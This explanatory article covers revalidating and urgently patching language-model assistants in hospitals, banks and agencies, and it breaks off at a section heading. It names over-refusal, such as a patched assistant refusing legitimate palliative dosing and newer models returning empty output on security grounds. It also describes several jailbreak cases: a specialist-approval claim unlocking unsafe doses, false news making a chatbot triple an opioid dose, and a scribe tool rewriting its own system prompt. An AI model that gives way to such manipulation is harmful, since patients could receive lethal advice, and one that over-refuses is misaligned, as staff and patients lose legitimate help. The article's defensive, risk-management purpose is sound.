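# Urgent safety fixes for AI models in medical, financial and government systems

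## What is being fixed, and what revalidation protects

Hospitals, banks and government agencies use AI systems to draft letters, answer staff questions and help with decisions about people. Many of these systems run on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Before these institutions rely on a system, they gather documented evidence that it does its job. Sometimes a dangerous behaviour turns up later. A safety patch changes the working system to stop that behaviour, but it also puts the earlier evidence in doubt.

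In an invented example, hospital staff look up drug doses with an assistant that a software company built on a language model rented from an AI developer. A pharmacist notices that once a user types that a specialist has already approved a higher dose, the assistant stops following the hospital's limits and answers with a dose several times the safe maximum. The pharmacist has found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its rules forbid.

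The flaw can harm patients throughout the exposure window, which runs from its discovery until someone has fixed or contained it everywhere the system is in use. A hasty fix can harm other patients, such as a palliative-care patient who has grown tolerant to opioids and needs a dose that the patched assistant now refuses to discuss.

### The parts that can change

A nurse's question passes through several parts of the system before an answer appears. The surrounding program, ordinary code written by the software company, receives the question and joins it to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model gets before the user's first message. Here, they instruct the model to stay within the limits in the hospital's drug list. Connected tools fetch the patient's weight and kidney function from the medical record and the drug's entry from the list. The model uses its weights, the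 billions of numbers set in training, to turn all of this text into an answer. A filter, either a separate program or a second model, then checks the answer and may block it. If the answer passes, the surrounding program displays it on the screen.

A fix could go into any of these places. The AI developer could retrain the weights. The software company could add a sentence to the system prompt, write a filter that compares every dose with the drug list, use a calculator tool for the arithmetic, or make the program hold back high doses until a pharmacist confirms them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gave a similar list of what may change over a device's life in an August 2026 discussion paper. The list includes the model, prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails, orchestration logic and user interface, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input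 on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

In the same paper, FDA proposes to evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured", and not the model alone (quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). The paper is a request for comments and is not binding. Under this approach, however, a company that rewrites one line of the system prompt has changed the device it tested, even if the model's weights stay the same.

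### Validation, revalidation and change control

Validation is documented evidence that a system does what its intended use requires. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), written for conventional software, centers its definition on "confirmation by examination and provision of objective evidence". FDA distinguishes validation from verification, which checks the output of one development stage against the requirements for that stage. For the hospital assistant, verification might show that the lookup tool returns the right line of the drug list. Validation has to show that nurses who use the finished assistant on a ward get safe doses.

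Software needs this kind of evidence because, unlike a machine part, it does not wear out and gives no warning before it fails. It also follows different paths for different inputs, so a defect on a rarely used path can go unnoticed for years. Testing cannot remove all doubt, and a developer "cannot test forever", as FDA put it. The agency therefore describes validation as building a level of confidence, with more evidence where a failure would do more harm.

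Revalidation means validating a system again after a change. FDA asks for it in ordinary software because a seemingly small local change can have large effects elsewhere in the system, but it doesn't ask developers to start over. The developer first analyses how far the effects of the change could reach. Regression testing then checks the parts that the change might have damaged unintentionally. A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it.

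The saving in effort comes from that first analysis. An engineer who edits a billing routine can trace which other routines call it, test those, and have some justification for not retesting the rest. If nobody can trace a change's effects, choosing what to retest is guesswork.

Change control sets out who must assess, approve, test and record a change before it goes live. The European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015), a guideline for factories that make medicines, defines it as a system in which qualified people from the relevant disciplines review "proposed or actual changes" that might affect validated status. They assess what the change could disturb, plan any new validation, review the supporting data and approve the change. Where appropriate, they check afterwards that it worked. For the dose assistant, the reviewers might be a pharmacist, a doctor and an engineer. The engineer may see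 that a new instruction blocks the jailbreak, but the pharmacist is more likely to ask about palliative care. Their record also lets an investigator work out which version of the assistant a nurse consulted on a given night.

Fixes can still be made quickly. An emergency change goes live before the usual approval or assessment, which the people responsible complete afterwards. Medicines manufacturing has a comparable exception, which the European Commission calls concurrent validation. Where the benefit to patients is strong, a manufacturer may begin routine production before completing its validation programme, provided that it justifies and documents the decision and that authorised staff approve it. Reviewers can also do some of their work in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a predetermined change control plan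 (PCCP), in which a device maker lists planned changes and the methods for testing them. The agency reviews the plan together with the device.

### Evidence from one version may not hold for the next

A new version of a language model may get questions wrong that the old version got right, even though it usually scores higher on average. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for these "negative flips" in successive releases of openly available models, using general knowledge, mathematics and programming questions. One model had correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

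They define the negative flip rate as

Pr[c_new = 0 | c_old = 1],

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In words, it is the chance that the new version is wrong on a question that the old version got right. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the old model behind the assistant answers 900 of 1,000 dosing questions correctly and the new model answers 920. The new model may have gained 65 answers and lost 45. The average shows an improvement of 20, while the negative flip rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. A ward that had come to rely on those 45 answers is worse off.

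Sheng and Lu found that the old model's uncertainty only partly explained the flips, and explained less on harder tasks, so testers can't find all the lost answers by looking where the old model was unsure. No single warning sign worked best across all the updates they examined. Their models were small, and the questions were not about medicine. The updates were whole new releases, so the study provides little evidence of how much damage a narrow patch does. It does show that a better average is poor evidence about any particular answer.

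Rollback, a return to the earlier version, can cause the same problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive models' judgements of whether documents matched a search query with human judgements. After a clearly successful update, rolling back could lose a larger share of correct judgements than the update itself had lost. In the hospital's case, rolling back the patch would also bring back the jailbreak.

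Institutions protect their evidence by asking for a pinned version, a fixed release of a model that the supplier promises not to change. The alternative is often a general product name, which the supplier can point at a new model at any time. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes how providers update weights, safety policies and the systems that run the model while customers keep using the same address. It cites a 2025 incident at the AI developer Anthropic, in which routing and output faults degraded a model's answers even though the interface used by customers' programs had not changed.

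It is unclear how far a pinned model version can be trusted to stay the same. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), researchers ran the same experiment on one dated release of OpenAI's GPT-4o eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. An effect that was strong in May had vanished completely in June, and they concluded that the model had silently changed. This is one case, and outsiders cannot tell whether the weights or the serving system changed. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), updates markedly shifted how models marked essays, but the researchers could not separate these two causes because the models all ran on a hosted platform. They noted that separating them would take fixed copies of openly available weights.

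Pinning a model version keeps its validation evidence applicable, but it also keeps the flaw. If the AI developer retrains its model to resist the dose jailbreak, the hospital can get that repair only by moving to a new version, for which its old validation file provides little evidence.

### Where a language model strains the method

Language models commonly pick each next word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A test that passes today can therefore fail tomorrow even if nothing has changed, which conventional validation assumes won't happen. Chishti and colleagues saw identical prompts pass every check in one run and fail in another, so a single pass means little. If the assistant gives the unsafe dose in 2% of attempts, a tester who tries five times has about a 90% chance (0.98⁵) of missing it. A tester who tries 50 times will still miss it more than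 a third of the time.

Engineers can reduce the randomness, as Sheng and Lu did for their comparisons by always taking the most likely next word. That helps when a question is repeated exactly, but nurses do not all phrase a question the same way. The FDA pointed out in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its advisers, that slight rewording can change a generative model's answer.

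A second problem concerns the impact analysis on which revalidation depends. The weights contain no separate dosing routine that an engineer could edit in isolation, because the model also uses the same weights to summarise charts and translate leaflets. The system prompt is easier to read, but a change to it can affect just as many tasks, because the model receives it with every question. For example, an instruction never to state a dose above the limit might also stop the assistant from summarising the record of a patient who has already had such a dose. Declining legitimate requests in this way is called over-refusal.

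Chishti and colleagues saw uneven effects of this sort when they gave 25 programming prompts to a series of Anthropic's models. Code for databases and logins kept working, but tasks that required a strict data format failed in various ways. Several newer models returned an empty result on security grounds where an older one had produced the data. The trial was small, run by hand, and compared whole model versions, so it doesn't show how often a one-line patch causes side effects. It does give a reason to look for them in tasks far removed from the fix.

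The range of possible inputs is the hardest part. If a form asks for a patient's weight, testers can check the lowest and highest permitted values and a few points between, but free text has no such limits. FDA called it unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input to a generative model. Deliberate attacks make the problem harder. Once the software company has blocked the claim about a specialist's approval, a user may say that the pharmacy system is down, switch languages, or approach the dose over several messages. Testing can support the statement that this attack and a list of variants no longer work, but not that all attacks will fail.

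Some regulators saw such difficulties as a reason to keep these models out of critical work. A 2025 European draft on AI in medicines manufacturing did so, but by mid-2026 the European Medicines Agency was reassessing the exclusion, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. FDA's discussion paper leans toward allowing them. Innolitics reports that the agency would borrow from medical boards, which do not test a doctor on every case the doctor might meet. It would first test a model's competence broadly, then confirm its performance in realistic settings and keep checking it in use. This approach seems more workable, but it validates a model on only a sample of cases, and an urgent patch leaves less time for sampling.

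### Who finds a flaw, who can fix it and who answers for it

Four parties share the work. The third column below is a rough guide, because who notices a flaw first depends on what is needed to detect it.

| Party | In the example | Flaws it is well placed to find | What it can change | What it usually answers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The AI developer that trains the model | Jailbreaks that work in many products | Weights and the hosted service | Its model, on the terms of its contracts |
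| System maker | The company that built the assistant | Faults in how the parts work together | System prompt, filters, tools, surrounding program | The safety of the finished product |
| Operator | The hospital | Wrong answers in daily use | Local settings, staff access, whether the assistant runs at all | The care of its patients |
| Regulator | FDA or its counterpart elsewhere | Patterns in reports from many sites | Nothing directly, though it can press the others to act | Oversight of the product |

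Outsiders also find flaws. Green, in *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*, reported that a security firm had jailbroken a note-taking assistant used in New Zealand's emergency departments. The assistant's maker said it had already found and fixed the problem itself. For a bank or government agency, its own supervisor takes the regulator's role. An institution that builds its own assistant on another company's model is both the system's maker and its operator.

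The company that puts a medical device on the market must show that the device is safe, often without seeing how the provider of its AI model trained or tested the model. The provider also shapes when the model refuses, how it formats answers and when versions change, as Hall Render notes. FDA had described the same situation for older bought-in software, where the manufacturer "gives up software life cycle control, but still bears the responsibility", and it repeated those words for generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three ways such a device may change: the device company's own updates, the continuing evolution of the model, and updates by an outside model developer.

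The pharmacist's discovery sets off work in several organisations, at different speeds. The AI developer may be able to weaken the jailbreak in the model itself, but it has other customers and does not know the hospital's drug list. The software company can write a dose filter sooner, but must then show what else the filter blocks. The hospital can switch the assistant off that same afternoon, but its staff would then lose whatever help they had come to rely on.

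## Judging the urgency of a flaw and limiting harm before a fix exists

At first, the hospital has only one pharmacist's report of one bad answer. The hospital and the software company have to reproduce the behaviour, find out which versions and sites share it, rate its urgency, contain it and tell the people who use the assistant, though not necessarily in that order. If a wrong dose could kill someone that night, the hospital should block dose questions first and investigate afterwards. It can unblock them if the report turns out to be mistaken.

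### Reproducing the report and finding where the flaw exists

A tester first tries to reproduce the assistant's misbehavior away from patients. Because the model's answers vary, the tester repeats the attack many times and notes how often it works. The record should include the exact wording, the model version, the system prompt and the connected tools. Testing a few rewordings helps show whether the flaw depends on one phrase or on something broader.

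Someone also has to save the logs before anyone changes the system. Inside Privacy's *CISA releases binding operational directive on prioritizing security updates based on risk* summarises a recommended timetable for doing this with ordinary software. The timetable comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the computer security of civilian federal agencies. It starts when CISA lists a flaw that attackers are already using. Within two hours, an agency works out whether the flaw calls for the fastest response. Between hours 2 and 24, it collects evidence, including data that disappears when a computer loses power, and then applies critical patches. Containment begins between hours 6 and 24. Analysts study the evidence on the second day and report by hour 72. For the dose assistant, the most valuable evidence is the record of past conversations,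 because it shows which patients may already have received an unsafe dose.

A dispute in early 2026 shows how the handling of a flaw report can go wrong. Mindgard, an AI security testing company, had fed false regulatory news to the public medical chatbot of the health company Doctronic, and the chatbot then tripled a dose of the opioid OxyContin. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* gives Mindgard's account of what followed. Mindgard wrote to Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message two days later that the issue was resolved. On 27 January it replied that the flaws remained and that it planned to publish. The ticket closed again two days later. In the replies that Axios quotes, Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle defends the company's testing but does not discuss the ticket. An automated closing message is not evidence that anyone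 repeated the attack, so a report like this should stay open until a named person has rerun the attack, with variants, and seen it fail.

Mindgard and Doctronic also disagreed about which systems had the flaw. Mindgard had tested only Doctronic's public chatbot, not the system that was renewing prescriptions in a Utah pilot without a doctor's direct sign-off. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, Pavelle described the Utah system as structurally different. It can renew only medicines a patient already takes, from a list of 190 that excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin. It checks doses against outside databases and passes anomalies to a physician. Utah's Office of AI Policy sided with Doctronic and said it had known of such risks when it designed the pilot's safeguards. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, answered that his company could neither prove nor disprove that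 a separate version existed.

If Pavelle's description is accurate, a false dose in the conversation can't become a false prescription, because program code outside the model decides what the system may renew. Mindgard did not test that code, so the public evidence for it consists of statements by the company and its state partner. People who use the public chatbot have less protection. Doctronic says a physician reviews every prescription outside Utah too, but that review can't catch bad advice that someone reads and follows.

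The dose assistant's maker has to work out whether each hospital it supplies has the flaw. One site may have added a filter that another lacks, or may still run an older system prompt. Without a list of each site's configuration, the company has to assume that they all have the flaw.

### FDA's test of controlled and uncontrolled risk

FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) advises device makers to rate a security flaw by how easily someone could exploit it and how badly a patient could be hurt. The guidance is non-binding and FDA wrote it for conventional software, but much of it also applies to jailbreaks.

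FDA concedes that the probability of an attack is often very hard to estimate. A maker without data may assume a reasonable worst case or simply set the probability to one. The agency would rather see a scoring tool, and gives version 3.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System as an example. Its factors cover:

- where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, and what access or help from a user it needs;
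- whether the effects spread beyond the flawed component, and how far they damage confidentiality, integrity and availability;
- how mature the attack code is, what remedy exists, and how reliable the report is.

For severity, FDA suggests five levels. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Level | Harm to the patient | An error by the dose assistant that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
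| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort | Slightly too much of a mild laxative |
| Minor | Temporary injury or impairment that needs no professional care | An antihistamine dose that leaves a patient drowsy for an afternoon |
| Serious | Injury or impairment that needs professional care | Too much insulin, so that staff must treat low blood sugar |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or life-threatening injury | An antibiotic overdose that permanently damages hearing |
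| Catastrophic | Death | An opioid overdose that stops a patient's breathing |

The maker can then place the flaw on a grid of exploitability against severity. Some flaws fall in an unclear middle area, but FDA still wants a yes-or-no answer. Risk is controlled if what remains, after counting the safeguards already in place, is low enough to accept. Otherwise it is uncontrolled, and the maker should reduce it as quickly as possible. (Makers who tell customers within 30 days and distribute a fix within 60 can, on certain conditions, avoid one reporting duty.)

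A forced choice is useful because it stops a committee from calling the flaw "medium" and waiting for its next meeting. The answer also depends on the site. The dose jailbreak might count as controlled in a hospital where a pharmacist checks each order against the drug list, but as uncontrolled on a ward where a nurse prepares the drug directly from the on-screen instructions.

FDA's definitions suit jailbreaks better than its scoring tool does. FDA counts accidental exploits, so the definition covers a nurse who may set off the dose assistant's flaw by truthfully typing that a specialist has approved a higher dose. But the scoring tool measures damage to a computer and its data, and a jailbroken assistant can give a lethal answer without leaking data, altering records or shutting down. Anyone who can write a sentence can carry out this attack, so it seems safest to set the probability of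 exploitation to one and judge urgency by severity.

Banks and government agencies would need a different severity scale from the FDA's, which counts only physical injury as patient harm and excludes the loss of confidential health records. A bank would have to decide for itself how a wrongly refused loan compares with a leaked account number.

### CISA's deadlines

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (June 2026) requires civilian federal agencies to fix ordinary software vulnerabilities within a time that depends on four questions: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker could automate every step of the attack, and whether a successful attack would give partial or total control of the system. CISA publishes the answers to the last three, but each agency must determine exposure itself because it depends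 on the agency's own network.

The sixteen combinations give the deadlines below, as reproduced in Netzer (2026), *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*. "Check" means the agency must also investigate whether an attacker has already broken in.

| System and flaw | Automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Not automatable, partial control |
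|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly exposed, in catalogue | 3 days + check | 3 days | 3 days + check | 14 days |
| Publicly exposed, not in catalogue | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not exposed, in catalogue | 3 days + check | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not exposed, not in catalogue | 60 days | 60 days | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade |

In *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), the security software company Tenable interprets the directive as requiring a fix within three days and a check for every catalogued flaw that gives an attacker total control, even one that is neither exposed nor automatable. Tenable and Netzer differ only on this last case, for which Netzer's copy of the table gives 14 days. An agency with such a flaw should follow the table in the directive's own appendix.

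Agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026, so there is no record yet of how well they work. In CISA's analysis of one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day class and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), CISA's guidance does not cover flaws that attackers use before the catalogue lists them or flaws that have no patch, and a newly found jailbreak may well be both.

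An agency gets a later deadline if it takes the system off the public internet. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, gives suppliers similar flexibility. A supplier need not fully repair a flaw once it has limited the flaw enough that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach it from the internet.

### Rating a flaw that has no catalogue number

Suppose a federal hospital runs the dose assistant on its internal network. The system is not publicly exposed, and the jailbreak is not in the catalogue. An attacker could automate the jailbreak, because a script can type text, but would gain at most partial control of the system, and arguably none. The table gives 60 days for this case, or 14 if the assistant were open to the public. Neither figure reflects the risk of a patient dying, because the questions measure how far an attacker controls a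 computer. They would better suit an assistant with access to payments or official records, where a jailbreak might let an outsider act with the agency's authority.

Another obstacle is that CISA identifies catalogue entries by CVE number, the standard reference for a publicly known software vulnerability. A jailbreak usually has no CVE number, so it stays in the "not in catalogue" rows even if thousands of people are using it.

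A partial exception came in April 2025, when the CERT Coordination Center, a software security group at Carnegie Mellon University, gave two jailbreaks a single reference number from its own system, VU#667211. One jailbreak used a fictional scenario, and the other asked the model how it should not reply. The center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists products from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that were vulnerable to the first. Almost the same wording worked on all of them. Operators could now use a shared number to refer to the problem, but it is not a CVE number and does not fit CISA's table.

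The CERT Coordination Center's notice also gave little information about repairs. It said that various companies had altered their services, but it listed the status of six of the seven companies in its response table as unknown. The seventh, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, called the finding a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. A hospital that rented one of these models could not have learned from the notice whether its version was safe.

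The center rated the jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own", but thought the risk was higher because they worked on so many products. That rating applied to general-purpose chatbots, where the main danger is that someone obtains instructions for a crime. In a dose assistant, the same weakness could count as catastrophic on FDA's scale.

FDA's method is the better starting point for assessing a jailbreak because it begins with the injury the flaw could cause. CISA's questions about public exposure and automation are worth adding because these factors determine how many people a flaw could reach in a day. FedRAMP tells cloud suppliers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence otherwise, which is a sensible default for text-based attacks.

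### When harm depends on what the user does

Severity is harder to judge when exploiting a flaw requires the user to take part. Heidi, the note-taking assistant that Mindgard jailbroke in New Zealand, is meant only to turn consultations into clinical notes. According to Green, Mindgard got it to rewrite its own system prompt, after which it offered diagnoses and instructions for serious crimes. About 1,250 doctors and other front-line staff in emergency departments were using the tool. Mindgard's findings were public by 23 March 2026. Heidi's head of security, Seb Welsh, said the company had noticed the flaw in December 2025, according to *Doctors AI assistants vulnerable to manipulation through simple tricks* (2026).

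Asked what could actually happen to users, Welsh said "nothing". A user would have to manipulate their own session through several deliberate steps and then choose to act on the result. Health New Zealand, which runs the country's public hospitals, called the flaw a minor issue confined to one test session, with no patient information at risk. Mindgard's Jim Nightingale was more worried that doctors would trust the tool because their hospital had approved it, and might gradually start asking it for diagnoses without noticing that this went beyond its intended use.

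Heidi has the stronger case on the deliberate attack. A doctor who tricks a note-taker into describing a crime could do the same with any chatbot, and gains no access to anyone else's data. The harm Nightingale worries about could happen without bad intent, but the method Mindgard found took too much work for a busy doctor to follow by accident, and Green reports no case of it. Under the FDA's test, the risk looks controlled if the company's early fixes work, but the public evidence that they do is the company's own statement.

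The dose assistant is more dangerous, even though its jailbreak produces less shocking output. A nurse can trigger the jailbreak with one plausible sentence during ordinary work, and nurses ask the assistant questions in order to act on the answers.

### Containment options and their costs

Containment limits the harm a flaw can do but does not fix it. The FDA calls safeguards that users can apply from outside a device "compensating controls." For example, a hospital can disconnect a device from its network if the device can work safely alone. The agency says a control should not introduce more risk than the original flaw, a condition that applies equally well to AI systems.

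| Option | For the dose assistant | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off one function | Block dose questions but keep chart summaries | Staff look up doses by hand | A dose may still appear in a summary |
| Require human sign-off | A pharmacist confirms each dose before the nurse sees it | Pharmacists' time, and delays at night | Hurried reviewers may approve without checking |
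| Restrict users | Only pharmacists keep access | Nurses lose the tool | Trusted users can still trigger the flaw innocently |
| Return to the last validated version | Restore the previous release | Later improvements and repairs | The older version may share the flaw |
| Withdraw it fully | Switch the assistant off everywhere | All of the help it gave | Staff may have no practised substitute |

The software company should use the program around the model to block a function, for example by removing the dosing screen and holding back any answer that contains a dose. Adding an instruction to the system prompt not to discuss doses is not enough alone, because it depends on the model obeying instructions, which is what the jailbreak defeats. Doctronic's defence of the Utah pilot relies on limits enforced by the surrounding program.

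Human sign-off works only if the reviewer has independent information. A pharmacist can catch an unsafe dose by checking the assistant's answer against the drug list, but may be persuaded by the assistant's explanation if that is all they read. Sign-off also takes time. Doctronic's physicians have been reviewing the output of every patient interaction, one of them told MedCity News. That may be reasonable in a small pilot, but it uses up the doctors' time that the system is meant to save.

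The harm from withdrawing a tool is easy to underestimate, because the patients who lose out are harder to identify than a patient who receives a wrong dose. The public broadcaster RNZ (2025) reported that, according to Heidi's maker, the tool had cut the average time for writing notes from 17 minutes to 4 in trials. New Zealand's health minister told RNZ that a doctor using it sees one more patient per shift on average. The maker and the minister both had reasons to present the tool favourably, but if they are even roughly right, switching it off in every emergency department would lengthen queues that same day. Doctronic's other chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, made a similar argument about patients who die because they can't get their medicines. MedCity News puts preventable US deaths from missed medication at about 125,000 a year, but many of those patients can't afford the drugs, and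 a refill bot would not help them.

The hospital should generally choose the narrowest measure it can show to be effective. For the dose assistant, that probably means blocking dose questions. If the tester can still get a dose out of the chart summaries an hour later, the hospital should withdraw the whole assistant, since nurses can use the drug list and phone the pharmacy for a night.

### Returning to an earlier version

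Aviation has a large, well-documented example of a software rollback under strict certification, though the software was conventional rather than AI. In October 2025, an Airbus A320 operated by JetBlue pitched down without a command from the pilots, and 15 injuries were reported. Investigators found that intense solar radiation might have corrupted flight-control data, according to Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025).

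On 28 November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace or modify a flight-control computer known as L104 so that aircraft flew with the version called L103+. Under EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2025-0268-E* (2025), airlines had to do this before an aircraft's next flight after the end of 29 November, but they could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where engineers could do the work. On newer aircraft, the fix essentially reversed a recent software update and took a few hours at most, while some older ones needed new hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). By 1 December, fewer than 100 of the about 6,000 aircraft that might have been affected still needed modification, according to Airbus (2025).

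Good records kept the work manageable. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 US-registered aircraft, but only about 550 had a configuration that might need the change. The agency estimated three hours of labour for each. Both regulators also postponed part of their normal procedure. EASA issued its order without full consultation, and the FAA invited public comments only in January, more than a month after the work became compulsory.

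A hospital can act as quickly only if, as with the airlines, the fault is tied to one version, an approved earlier version is free of it, and there is a record of what is installed where. For an AI system, the earlier version means the whole validated combination of model, system prompt, filters and tool settings. The model provider must still offer the old model, and the software company must have kept the other parts. If the old prompt runs on a newer model, nobody has validated that combination.

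Rolling back to an older version helps only if that version lacks the flaw. The jailbreaks in the CERT Coordination Center's notice worked with almost the same wording on products from several companies, so one company's latest update is unlikely to have caused them. Garraghan and Doctronic's executives, who agreed on little else, both described the chatbot's weakness as general to language models. Before rolling back, the software company should run the reproduced attack against the old version as many times as it did against the new one. If the attack began to work only after last month's change to the system prompt, restoring the old prompt may be enough. If it works on every version the company has kept, a rollback won't stop it and may bring back other flaws that later updates had fixed.

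### Telling users

Users need a warning as soon as they can act on it, which is usually long before a fix exists. For uncontrolled risks, FDA asks device makers to describe the flaw and its likely impact, explain any compensating controls, and say that they are working on a fix and will announce it. FDA doesn't consider the maker's work complete if the notice gives customers no way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

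The notice has to be specific enough for nurses to know what to do differently on their next shift. For the dose assistant, it might tell staff that the assistant will stop answering dose questions at three o'clock, that they should use the drug list or call the pharmacy instead, and that they should report any patient who received a dose above the listed maximum on the assistant's advice. The notice need not include the wording of the attack, which could help someone repeat it at a hospital that has not yet acted.

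## Deciding how long to test before release

Suppose the software company has a fix for the dose assistant that stops the pharmacist's original attack. It can release the fix this afternoon or keep testing it. Each further day of testing prolongs any harm that still gets past the hospital's containment and keeps nurses looking up doses by hand. But a poorly tested fix may hurt patients whom the flaw would not have affected. For instance, an instruction to be careful with doses might lead the assistant to recommend the lowest listed dose for everyone, including a patient with a severe infection who needs the full dose of an antibiotic.

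A simple formula can compare these two harms. Nobody will know its inputs exactly, but the formula helps the company see which inputs are most worth changing.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of a faulty fix

Let t be the number of days the company spends testing a finished fix before releasing it. Let a be the cost of one day's delay, meaning the harm the flaw still does despite containment plus the daily cost of the containment itself. Waiting t days costs

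a · t.

The cost of releasing the fix depends on four more numbers:

- q, the chance that the fix is seriously faulty before anyone has tested it;
- k, the rate at which testing finds faults;
- D, the harm a faulty fix does per day;
- d, the number of days until someone withdraws it.

If each day of testing removes the same share of the remaining risk, the chance that a serious fault survives t days is q · e^(−kt), where e is about 2.718. With k = 0.5, for example, each day removes about 39% of the risk that was left. A surviving fault does D · d of harm, so the total expected harm is

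C(t) = a · t + q · e^(−kt) · D · d.

The first term grows by a every day. The second shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly, because testers have fewer faults left to find. The total is lowest when a little more testing would save exactly as much as it costs, which is where the derivative of C is zero:

a − k · q · D · d · e^(−kt) = 0.

Solving for t gives the best delay:

t* = (1/k) · ln(k · q · D · d / a).

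If k · q · D · d is smaller than a, the logarithm is negative and the company should release the fix immediately, since even the first tests would prevent less harm than the delay would cause. The formula excludes harm that occurred before the fix was ready, because no decision about testing can undo it. Taking a month rather than a day to write the fix therefore gives a company no more reason to skip testing.

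### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let one unit of harm be an injury that needs treatment, and suppose at first that nobody has contained the flaw, which does 2 units of harm a day. The untested fix has a 20% chance of being seriously faulty, and testing finds faults at a rate of 0.5. A faulty fix would do 30 units of harm a day for three days. It would do much more harm than the flaw because it could affect every dose question, while the flaw harms only patients whose nurse happens to trigger it.

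Releasing at once has an expected cost of 0.2 × 30 × 3 = 18 units. The best delay is

t* = (1/0.5) · ln(0.5 × 18 / 2) = 2 · ln 4.5 ≈ 3.0 days.

By then the chance of a serious fault has fallen from 20% to about 4.4%. Expected harm is 10 units, of which 6 come from waiting and 4 from faults the testers may have missed.

The company doesn't need to release on exactly that day, because releasing a day earlier or later raises expected harm only to about 10.5 units. But after about nine days, expected harm exceeds the 18 units from releasing with no testing, and after two weeks it reaches 28.

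| Situation | Changed input | Best delay | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | None | 3.0 days | 10.0 |
| Free containment removes 90% of the flaw's harm | a = 0.2 | 7.6 days | 1.9 |
| Someone withdraws a faulty fix within 6 hours | d = 0.25 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both | a = 0.2, d = 0.25 | 2.6 days | 0.9 |

Containment lengthens the best testing period because less harm occurs during the wait. If the company can quickly withdraw a faulty fix, the best period is shorter, since the fix has little time to do harm. Either change cuts expected harm by more than four-fifths, a reduction the company could not achieve through any choice of release date alone.

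Containment usually does some harm of its own, however. If it adds c units of harm a day, then a = 0.2 + c. The hospital should contain the flaw if c is less than 1.8, because a is then below its original value of 2. If the pharmacists' extra work did 1 unit of harm a day, the best delay would be about four days and expected harm about 7.2 units. At 2.5 units a day, containment would do more harm than the flaw.

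### Where the formula can mislead

All five inputs are guesses, and the people making them may have a stake in the answer. Engineers who wrote the fix may underestimate q, while a manager who expects blame for a bad update may overestimate D. Trying a range of values is safer than arguing over one. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams present an economic model of patching that treats new patches as shocks to a system's confidentiality and availability. They caution that practical uses will typically need richer models that include, for example, how much an organisation depends on each component.

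Adding the harms together also hides who suffers them. Delaying the fix leaves some patients at risk of an overdose, while a fix that makes the model refuse too often hurts palliative-care patients who need unusually high doses. A hospital may reasonably decide not to expose one group to a serious new risk for a small reduction in total harm. It has to make that ethical choice separately from the calculation of total harm.

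The formula also treats a as constant, but it can rise as attackers learn from publicity. Suppose someone posts the jailbreak online on the second day of testing, and its daily harm rises from 2 units to 20. In the worked example, another day of testing would then save at most about 3.3 units, less than the 20 units of harm during that day, so the company should release the fix immediately or strengthen the containment. Testers can repeat this comparison whenever the facts change.

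The value of d also needs care, because harm can continue after a company withdraws a fix. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update, but this did not restart the computers that the update had already crashed. Even when d is short, a fix can still do serious harm if D is very large. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $400 million in under an hour after a faulty software release in 2012.

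### How often fixes are faulty

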